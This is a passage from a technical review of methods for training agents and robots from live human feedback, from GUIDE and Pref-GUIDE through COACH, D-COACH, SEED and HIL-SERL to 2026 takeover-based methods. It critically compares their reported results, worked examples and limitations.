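- Theory of behaviour: watch a moving ball, then predict where it will be a second later.
- Mental rotation: find the shape that can't be rotated to match another.
- Mental fitting: find the piece that fits another.
- Spatial mapping: watch a video of an agent in a maze, then identify the maze.

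In the CREW study, people who did better at mental rotation, mental fitting and predicting a ball's movement trained better Find Treasure agents. People with faster reflexes trained better Hide-and-Seek agents. No test score was significantly linked to agent performance in Bowling. Nearly everyone did equally well at spatial mapping, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

GUIDE showed a similar pattern. People with higher overall test rankings trained better agents (p = 0.001), and mental rotation and mental fitting were the best predictors. Reflexes again mattered in Hide-and-Seek, plausibly because, as both papers explain, quick responses in a fast game are more likely to apply to the behaviour the trainer meant to judge.

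The CREW analysis compared five tests and an overall score with the results of three games and their total, 24 combinations in all. About one of these would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, and the study found several more. But the tests may not measure a specific talent for teaching. People who are attentive, or who often play video games, might do well both at the tests and at training an agent. Zhang and colleagues call the analysis an early exploration and draw no general conclusion from it.

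These differences between people remained with GUIDE, but they hindered training less. In both maze games, more trainers got their agents to a given level of performance with GUIDE than with c-Deep TAMER. In Bowling, the two methods performed similarly.

### Ratings that change during a session

GUIDE's imitation of the trainer assumes, as TAMER does, that a fixed function links each state and action to a rating. The GUIDE paper notes that people's criteria often change during training, and it supports the imitation only with examples. In two stretches of play that the network had not learned from, the network predicted ratings of about +0.2 when the agent reached the treasure and about −0.35 when it didn't. These examples show that the predictions can be sensible, but not how often they are, or whether the agent would have done just as well on the environment reward alone after the trainer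 left.

Ji and Chen looked for changes in rating standards in the recordings of all fifty trainers. They took short clips of three consecutive images and used DINO, a network already trained on a large collection of images, to turn each clip into a list of numbers. They then plotted the clips with similar ones close together and coloured each by its rating. If people rated similar behaviour consistently, neighbouring points would have similar colours. For most trainers, neighbouring points did not have similar colours, although this was less obvious in Bowling.

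For one trainer, Ji and Chen also searched for pairs of similar clips at least 100 steps apart. In some pairs, the clips looked almost identical but had very different ratings. They think the trainers' expectations rose, so that exploring a maze earned approval early on, but later the trainer expected the agent to head for the treasure. This explanation fits MacGlashan and colleagues' dog study.

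The maps clearly show inconsistent ratings, but they are weaker evidence that trainers' standards changed steadily. A distracted trainer who rates at random would produce the same mixture of colours, and so would a careful trainer who considers something the clip doesn't show, such as whether the agent has already searched that corridor. A better test is whether ratings of similar clips differ more when the clips are further apart in time. Ji and Chen don't report this, though one of their later experiments is relevant.

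Inconsistent ratings can also contain useful information. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* treats differences between its participants' ratings and the task score as a sign that people value things the score doesn't measure.

### Turning ratings into comparisons

Pref-GUIDE changes only what happens after the trainer leaves. A network learns to predict which of two clips she rated higher, rather than the ratings themselves, and it compares only clips from about the same time.

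The method takes ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, making 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the full range, or 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the pair counts as a tie. With ratings of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.30, for example, the first two clips tie and both rank above the third. The window then moves forward by one clip. A session with 1,200 ratings yields 1,191 windows and 53,595 comparisons, but only 10,755 distinct pairs because the windows overlap.

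The reward model gives each clip a number r, and the probability that the trainer prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A's number is higher by 1, for example, the probability is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used the same formula, but their participants compared clips directly, whereas Pref-GUIDE derives the comparisons from ratings that people gave while watching live.

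Comparing clips within a short window removes the effect of rising standards. Suppose a trainer becomes stricter and gives every clip c points less than she would have at the start. Within one window c hardly changes, so

(f_A − c) − (f_B − c) = f_A − f_B

and the order of the clips stays the same. This also covers Ji and Chen's example. Early in the session, exploring beats standing still, and later on, heading for the treasure beats exploring. The raw ratings for exploring conflict, but the two comparisons fit together in one ranking. The method can't help if the trainer reverses her ranking, because the comparisons would then conflict too.

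Ji and Chen started from the agents saved at the end of the GUIDE sessions and trained them for another 15 minutes in Bowling or 50 minutes in the mazes. With the top fifteen trainers, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With all fifty, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, evidently because comparisons can't make up for poor feedback.

Performance dropped when Ji and Chen removed the window and compared clips from anywhere in the session. This is better evidence of changing standards than the maps are, because purely random errors would do as much harm within a window as outside it. Performance also dropped when they stopped counting small differences as ties.

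### Fifty trainers voting

To reduce the influence of any one person's mistakes, Ji and Chen also let the trainers' models vote. Each of the fifty models decides which of two clips is better, or calls a tie. If 33 prefer the first clip, 12 prefer the second and 5 call a tie, the first clip gets a score of

(33 + 5 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.71

A final reward model learns from these scores, which reflect how large the majority was. The voting version did better than GUIDE and the individual version of Pref-GUIDE in every game, both with the top fifteen trainers and with all fifty.

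In both maze games it also beat DDPG with a reward designed by experts, which encouraged the agent to explore until it saw the target and then to get closer to it. The GUIDE paper had treated this reward as an upper bound on what a trainer could achieve, since it was immediate and free of errors. The result shows that the bound was too low, but not that fifty trainers are better than any reward an expert could write, since more time spent on the design might improve on this simple combination of exploration and distance.

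The vote also takes far more human time than the ten-minute sessions suggest. Fifty people giving feedback for ten minutes each adds up to over eight hours for one maze game, more than Christiano and colleagues' participants needed for any task. The reward model may be reusable for many agents, which would reduce the human time per agent, but success with voting isn't evidence that one person can teach an agent in minutes.

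In the mazes, training one model on everyone's combined comparisons worked less well than voting, but in Bowling it worked better. Ji and Chen attribute the maze result to trainers who gave conflicting ratings to similar clips. A simple majority vote, which treats a 26 to 24 split the same as 50 to 0, also did worse than a vote that kept the size of the majority.

The fifteen people with the lowest cognitive test scores make up 30 per cent of the group, and their models cast between 29 and 30 per cent of the winning votes in each game. Their models therefore agreed with the majority almost as often as everyone else's. If low scorers did train worse agents, the reason may have more to do with the timing or steadiness of their ratings than with a different idea of good play.

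## Mobile robots trained in minutes, and robot training with people since

Warnell and colleagues developed Deep TAMER with robots in mind, but they tested it only on Atari Bowling, and Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH only in Minecraft. Neither team used a robot. The claims that people have trained mobile robots in minutes belong to two other methods. COACH, the forerunner of Deep COACH, learned from good and bad signals on a wheeled robot in 2017, using image features that its designers had made by hand. D-COACH, from 2018 and 2019, learned from raw camera images, but its trainers gave corrective advice, which tells the robot which way to change an action. (The GoPiGo3 car in the DQN-TAMER demonstration did neither, because the only images in that system were of the trainer's face.)

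### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a Kinect camera. Every 33 milliseconds the robot drove forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. One of the researchers trained it using a Nintendo Wii controller with buttons for feedback of +1, −1 and +4. The behaviours it was taught involved a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top.

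| Behaviour | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|
| Push–pull | Drive towards the ball when it is far away, back off when it is near |
| Hide | Back off from the ball when it is near, turn away when it is far |
| Ball following | Drive to the ball |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder |
| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder |

The robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, including the time the trainer needed to check that it worked. The robot makes about 3,600 decisions in two minutes.

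A hand-written program picked out the colours of the ball and the cylinder in the robot's camera images, and added up how much of each colour appeared in every cell of an eight-by-eight grid. It then compared these amounts with three thresholds to get a rough measure of distance, since a nearby object fills more of the picture. COACH only had to learn how strongly each resulting feature should count towards each action.

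The +4 button rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session. Its eligibility trace used λ = 0.9999, so the credit it gave to earlier actions took 6,931 steps, or nearly four minutes, to fade by half, compared with about half a second for an ordinary signal. The trainer used +4 for lure training, a technique from animal training. They first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

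The researchers ran TAMER on the same robot. It learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, which the trainer had built up from simpler ones. It kept forgetting earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer used a rapid burst of praise to teach it to stay still near the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then praised it with a single press, and this weaker praise made it drive off.

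MacGlashan and colleagues give no success rates or number of trials, and their only trainer had helped to develop COACH. Their study shows that an expert can teach a robot simple behaviours in two minutes once somebody has solved the vision problem.

### From "bad" to "more left"

D-COACH extends a corrective method also called COACH, which here stands for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. That method also relied on hand-made features. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) replaced these features with a convolutional network, whose encoder they first trained as part of an autoencoder.

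Corrective advice suits actions that are numbers, such as a steering angle. For each number in the action, the advice h is −1 (less), 1 (more) or 0 (no comment). The agent turns it into a training label:

y = a + h·e

where a is the action the agent took and e is a fixed step size, which the researchers set to 1. The network then learns to output y when it sees that image. The whole loop is short:

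1. The network reads the image and outputs an action.
2. If the trainer gives advice, the agent computes the label and updates the network on it at once.
3. It also updates the network on a random mini-batch of stored labels, and adds the new one to the store.
4. Every ten steps it trains on another mini-batch, even if the trainer has given no advice.
5. When the store exceeds its limit (1,000 labels in the driving game), the agent deletes the oldest.

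In that driving game, Car Racing, steering runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Suppose the network outputs 0.2 on a straight road, so the car drifts right, and the trainer presses the left arrow. The label is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If each update closes 5 per cent of the gap between the output and the label, the first one moves the steering to 0.15. After ten updates on the same label, it is at

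−0.8 + 0.95¹⁰ = −0.20

and the car steers gently left. The label stays at −0.8, so further replay would eventually make the turn too sharp. The trainer then has to press the right arrow, which at this point adds a label of −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. Trained equally on both, the network settles at their average, zero, which is straight ahead.

The left arrow also reduces acceleration, since drivers usually slow down for a bend. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues built in several such links between controls because the links helped human trainers.

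A correction carries more information than a good or bad signal, and this advantage grows with the number of possible actions. Suppose the steering can take 21 settings, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the agent chooses 0.2, "bad" rules out only that setting and leaves 20, but "more left" leaves only the 12 below 0.2. A few corrections can therefore narrow the choice to a good angle, while an agent that receives only "bad" has to try one alternative after another.

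In return, D-COACH's trainers have to know which way to change an action while it is happening, whereas Deep TAMER's trainers could praise a throw they could not have planned. Advice about direction also makes no sense for choices without one, such as which chess piece to move.

D-COACH has no credit window either, so it applies advice to the step in which the advice arrives. By the estimate MacGlashan and colleagues use, people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, or 4 to 16 frames at the game's 20.5 frames a second. The delay probably does little harm on a long bend, where the same correction suits many frames in a row, but it would matter more in a task with sudden, short decisions.

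### A racing game and a small road

In Car Racing, the agent sees the track from above and has to drive round it quickly without leaving it. An experienced trainer taught D-COACH for about 75 minutes. The researchers compared the result with scores others had published for methods that learn from the environment reward.

| Method | Average score over 100 random tracks |
|---|---|
| DQN | 343 |
| A3C, continuous actions | 591 |
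| A3C, discrete actions | 652 |
| An unpublished entry by "ceobillionaires" | 838 |
| D-COACH, experienced trainer | 903 |
| World Model, which learns to predict the game | 906 |

An agent solves the game if it averages 900 or more. In twenty tests, the D-COACH agent's average over 100 tracks ranged from 895 to 909, so it is right at the threshold and level with the World Model. The other agents trained under different conditions, so the table compares their final quality but is little help in comparing how fast they learned. The agent that scored 903 was also trained by one experienced person. Ten people with about five minutes of practice trained agents too, and in a simpler pole-balancing task their agents did worse than those trained by a simulated trainer that made no mistakes.

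The team then put D-COACH on a real Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that drives on a model road. It learned to drive round the track, first with both lanes available and then in the right lane only. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2019) reports that an improved version learned a good policy from scratch in six minutes. This is the clearest case in these papers of a person teaching a mobile robot from camera images in minutes, but the work used a single, experienced trainer, included no baseline on the robot, and gave no score for the six-minute result.

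In the same paper, a robot arm with three joints and an overhead camera learned within twenty minutes to push an object off a work surface and to follow an object with its tip. In the second task, the average distance between the tip and the object over seven fifteen-minute sessions fell during training.

### What replay and the autoencoder contribute

Deep TAMER, Deep COACH and D-COACH all use a store of old signals and an autoencoder. Nobody tested Deep TAMER or Deep COACH with either one removed. The D-COACH paper tested its own method this way, so it provides the best evidence about both components.

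To test replay, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues used a simulated trainer, an agent that had already learned the task from a person. It compared its own action with the learner's and gave advice in the direction of the difference. The researchers made a set share of this advice wrong. The learner did better with replay when 20 per cent of the advice was wrong than it did without replay when all the advice was right.

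Much of this large effect comes from reusing corrections. At the simulated trainer's rate of advice and with a mini-batch of 100, an agent with the store should use each correction more than a hundred times before deleting it, rather than just once. Random mistakes also partly cancel out, as they do when a program misreads a trainer's face at random.

The simulated trainer gave advice on up to 60 per cent of the steps, or about twelve times a second. A person could only match that by holding down a key. Replay might help even more when advice is scarce, since each piece then matters more, but mistakes are also less likely to cancel out when few signals are stored.

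The first version of D-COACH needed a trained encoder before teaching could begin, and in the later comparison people had to record demonstrations to supply the training images. The 2019 version trains the encoder and the policy together, on the images that accompany the trainer's advice. The agent trains the autoencoder further whenever it reconstructs images badly, which suggests that the robot has reached somewhere unfamiliar. Otherwise, the agent keeps the encoder frozen and changes only the later layers.

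Pérez-Dattari and colleagues compared this version with two simpler ones on Car Racing and a simulated Duckiebot. They used a simulated trainer and 30 runs of each version.

| Version | Car Racing | Simulated Duckiebot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Best and most stable | Learned quickly |
| Encoder never frozen | Got worse for a while after 10 minutes | About the same as the full method |
| No autoencoder, so corrections train the whole network | Under half the full method's score after 20 minutes | Caught up after 17 minutes, but learned about five times as slowly |
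| DDPG, from the environment reward | No visible progress in 20 minutes | No visible progress in 20 minutes |

The autoencoder clearly helped in both driving tasks, although Anand and colleagues' tests on Atari had suggested that such encoders preserve little more than an untrained network does. The results may differ because of the size of the objects in the images. A road takes up much of the image, so an encoder trained to reconstruct the image has to preserve it, but the encoder can lose a ball that covers only a few pixels. Neither driving task tests whether an autoencoder can find small objects.

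DDPG's failure is a weak comparison because twenty minutes at Car Racing's frame rate gives it fewer than 25,000 steps, and Pérez-Dattari and colleagues themselves note that it needs millions. The failure does confirm that a robot couldn't learn these tasks with DDPG in an afternoon.

Ten people aged 20 to 27 then taught both versions of D-COACH for twenty minutes per task. The new version cut the human time needed to reach a given score by about 45 per cent in Car Racing and over 80 per cent with the simulated Duckiebot. Nearly all the saving came from skipping the demonstrations, because the two versions learned at almost the same rate once teaching began. Deep TAMER and Deep COACH could not save time this way, because their encoders trained on random play, which takes no human effort. They could still benefit from an encoder that keeps learning as the agent reaches new places.

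### Judging a plan before the robot moves

Robot arms are harder to train with live human reward than driving robots. A task such as making a hot dog takes hundreds of small movements, and a person can hardly tell whether a two-centimetre shift of the gripper was good. *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) gives the robot ready-made skills instead, such as picking up or pushing. Its method, SEED, chooses a skill and where to use it.

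The trainer sees the robot's choice drawn on a picture of the workspace. If the robot plans to pick up a broom, for example, a red dot shows where the gripper would go. She marks the plan good or bad with a key press, and early in training the robot carries it out only if she approves, so bad plans do no damage. Her feedback also comes before the action, so there is no delay to correct for.

As in TAMER, SEED trains a network to predict the trainer's signal. Two other networks learn to choose the skill and the position with the highest predicted signal. Most early plans are bad, so SEED draws equal numbers of good and bad stored examples. Deep TAMER draws at random, so praise has little weight in each update when it is rare.

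Hiranaka and colleagues tested SEED on three real tasks: sweeping a toy into a dustpan, putting a toy in a drawer and closing it, and cooking a hot dog. One person trained each task twice. SEED learned all three. TAMER, which the researchers had adapted to continuous movements, completed none of them with the same number of signals. The second run went much better than the first, which suggests that the trainers were learning too.

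SEED and TAMER received the same number of signals, but each signal to SEED covered about a hundred times as much robot activity, because one skill takes about 100 small movements. The result shows how much ready-made skills help, but it doesn't show that TAMER would fail with more feedback. The comparison also did not test learning from images, because both methods received object positions as a short list of numbers.

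The same difference affects the safety figures. In the sweeping task, the researchers recorded a safety violation in 1.11 per cent of SEED's decisions and 0.25 per cent of TAMER's. But if each of TAMER's small movements carries a 0.25 per cent risk, the chance of at least one violation in 100 of them is

1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰ = 22 per cent

which makes SEED far safer for the same amount of movement.

### Taking over the controls

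Since then, much of the work on real robots has moved from signals to takeovers, in which a person overrides the robot and controls it directly for a moment. A leading example is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, developed at Berkeley. Training goes through four stages:

1. An operator steers the arm through the task by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images.
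2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. The classifier supplies the environment reward, which is positive for a finished task and otherwise zero.
4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions, and then hands back control.

Each update draws half its examples from the demonstrations and takeovers, and half from the robot's practice, which also includes the takeovers. The robot therefore keeps learning from the few times a person showed it what to do, even when it has much more experience of its own.

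HIL-SERL uses ResNet-10 instead of a custom autoencoder. ResNet-10 is a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so there is no need to collect images beforehand. A network trained to label photographs also has to preserve what distinguishes one object from another, and an autoencoder does not have to, but none of these studies compares the two kinds of encoder directly.

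HIL-SERL trained twelve separate skills, and all reached a success rate of 100 per cent. For comparison, it also trained a robot to imitate people, using the same amount of human data. The table shows five of the twelve skills.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |
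| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt, with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

The abstract gives a range of 1 to 2.5 hours, which leaves out the timing belt. These times are longer than the Duckiebot's six minutes, but most of the tasks are much harder than following a road. The robots worked 1.8 times as fast on average as those trained by imitation, because practice let them improve on what people had shown them.

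Takeovers don't suit every task. For a robot learning to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower, the researchers used 30 demonstrations and no takeovers, since a person can't usefully correct such a fast motion partway through. They also warn operators against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, because these make the robot overestimate how well it is doing and can make training unstable.

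### A takeover as criticism

An operator who takes over the controls is, in effect, also giving negative feedback on what the robot was doing. HIL-SERL learns from what the operator does next but does not use this feedback. If the robot drifts away from a socket, the operator brings it back, and the plug goes in, HIL-SERL credits the success to every earlier step, including the drift. Several methods from 2026 try to correct this. They must work out which of the preceding steps the person objected to, a problem Knox and Stone already faced in 2009.

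Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, look for the mistake in the camera images. Their method, PACT, trains a network on the demonstrations to estimate how far along a task is, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. If the estimate falls before a takeover, PACT marks that stretch as the probable mistake. It then computes a penalty:

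penalty = max(Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action), 0)

Both action values refer to the moment of the takeover. For example, if the robot's action has a value of 0.6 and the person's has a value of 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. If the person's action has the higher value, the penalty is zero. PACT subtracts the full penalty from the learning target at the end of the marked stretch and less of it at earlier steps.

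On five real tasks, PACT had an average success rate of 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL. Average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47 to 32 per cent. Success on the hardest task, an assembly, rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent, but it was still far from reliable after two hours.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed window, lowering the values of up to ten steps before each takeover (one second at the robot's ten commands a second). The method also learns from successful human behaviour how much a good action should be worth, so the robot doesn't start out undervaluing what people showed it. It keeps the robot's actions close to the range that people have used, but doesn't restrict them within that range. A frozen ResNet-18 processes the images.

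ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success in 18 to 63 minutes on five real tasks, including inserting a plug and routing two cables. Its final success rates ranged from 91.7 to 100 per cent. Without the estimate of what human actions are worth, success on the cable task fell from 95 to 46.7 per cent. The limit on actions helped in four tasks, but the robot assembled gears slightly better without it.

### Late and inconsistent takeovers

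A one-second window works only if operators react within a second. To measure how consistent operators are, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two people 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. More than half of the takeovers differed by over ten frames, or a third of a second, from one viewing to the next. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The operators couldn't affect what happened in the videos, so they may have been less alert than they would be with a real robot.

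GAINS gives the robot a penalty of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 10 points for finishing the task. It learns the whole range of outcomes that might follow an action, then chooses cautiously by averaging only the worse part of that range. It doesn't estimate when the operator should have reacted.

Suppose one action always leads to a total reward of 4, while another leads to 10 half the time and −1 the other half. The second has the higher average, at 4.5. But if the robot averages only the worst 70 per cent of outcomes, the setting in the researchers' own illustration, the second action scores

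(0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10) / 0.7 = 2.1

and the robot takes the first. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded 90 per cent success within 35 to 60 minutes. In a simulated task, switching off the cautious choice lowered the success rate by 13.4 per cent and led to 28 more safety violations during training.

A robot also learns less from late takeovers, even when the person's actions are perfect. An operator who brakes just before a car hits a tree shows the car how to avoid trees, but not how to stay on the road. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested this with a simulated humanoid that learned by imitating takeovers. They used the same amount of data for each level of delay, and a program decided when to take over. The humanoid's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and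 3,343 with long ones.

In their remedy, LfDI, the person afterwards rates how late each takeover was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). LfDI learns from these ratings which behaviour tends to lead to takeovers, and trains the agent to avoid that behaviour. In a simulated highway task with human operators, 34 per cent of LfDI's drives ended in a crash or another driving failure, compared with 85 per cent for plain imitation of the takeovers, though LfDI drove a little more slowly. The difference was much smaller at a simulated intersection, where the rates were 40 and 45 per cent. The researchers did not test LfDI on a physical robot.

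### Replacing the operator with one demonstration

Takeovers need an attentive person for the whole session. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced that person with three rules based on a single recorded demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, works as follows:

- If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the nearby part of the recorded path, the system moves it back, unless that would undo progress.
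- If the arm stops making progress near the target, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten such corrections in an attempt, the system switches them off for good.

The last rule matters because a robot that always gets help may come to depend on it. When the researchers left the corrections on in a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined.

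AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts on each of six tasks after 8 to 45 minutes of training. A version without takeovers or automatic corrections, which began with 20 demonstrations, succeeded in between 0 and 20 of 50 attempts after the same training time. HIL-SERL also succeeded in all 50 attempts on every task. It was faster than AutoSERL at inserting a USB plug, equally fast at two tasks, and slower at the three that involved hanging something on a hook.

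Three of the 2026 papers thus report results for HIL-SERL on their own real tasks, and these results differ enormously.

| New method | Its result | HIL-SERL on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | 82.5% on average, after 63 minutes | 58.0% on average, after 81 minutes |
| ReF-HIL | 92 to 100% | 0 to 17% |
| AutoSERL | 100%, after 8 to 45 minutes | 100%, after 6 to 70 minutes |

Differences in tasks and robots probably don't fully explain a range from 0 to 100 per cent. In the AutoSERL comparison, every attempt began from the same position, which makes a task much easier to learn. In the ReF-HIL tests, the starting position varied and training took about an hour or less, whereas HIL-SERL's developers usually trained for longer. Researchers also tend to know their own method best. Luo and colleagues calculated the variation in their ReF-HIL results from repeated tests of the final policies,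 which doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The new methods' times and success rates are probably sound for the tasks tested, but their margins over HIL-SERL are much less certain.

AutoSERL's rules suit a narrow range of tasks, in which the robot holds one object and brings it to one target. The operator no longer touches the controls, but somebody still has to choose the safe points on the recorded path, and Liu and colleagues labelled the successes by hand during training.
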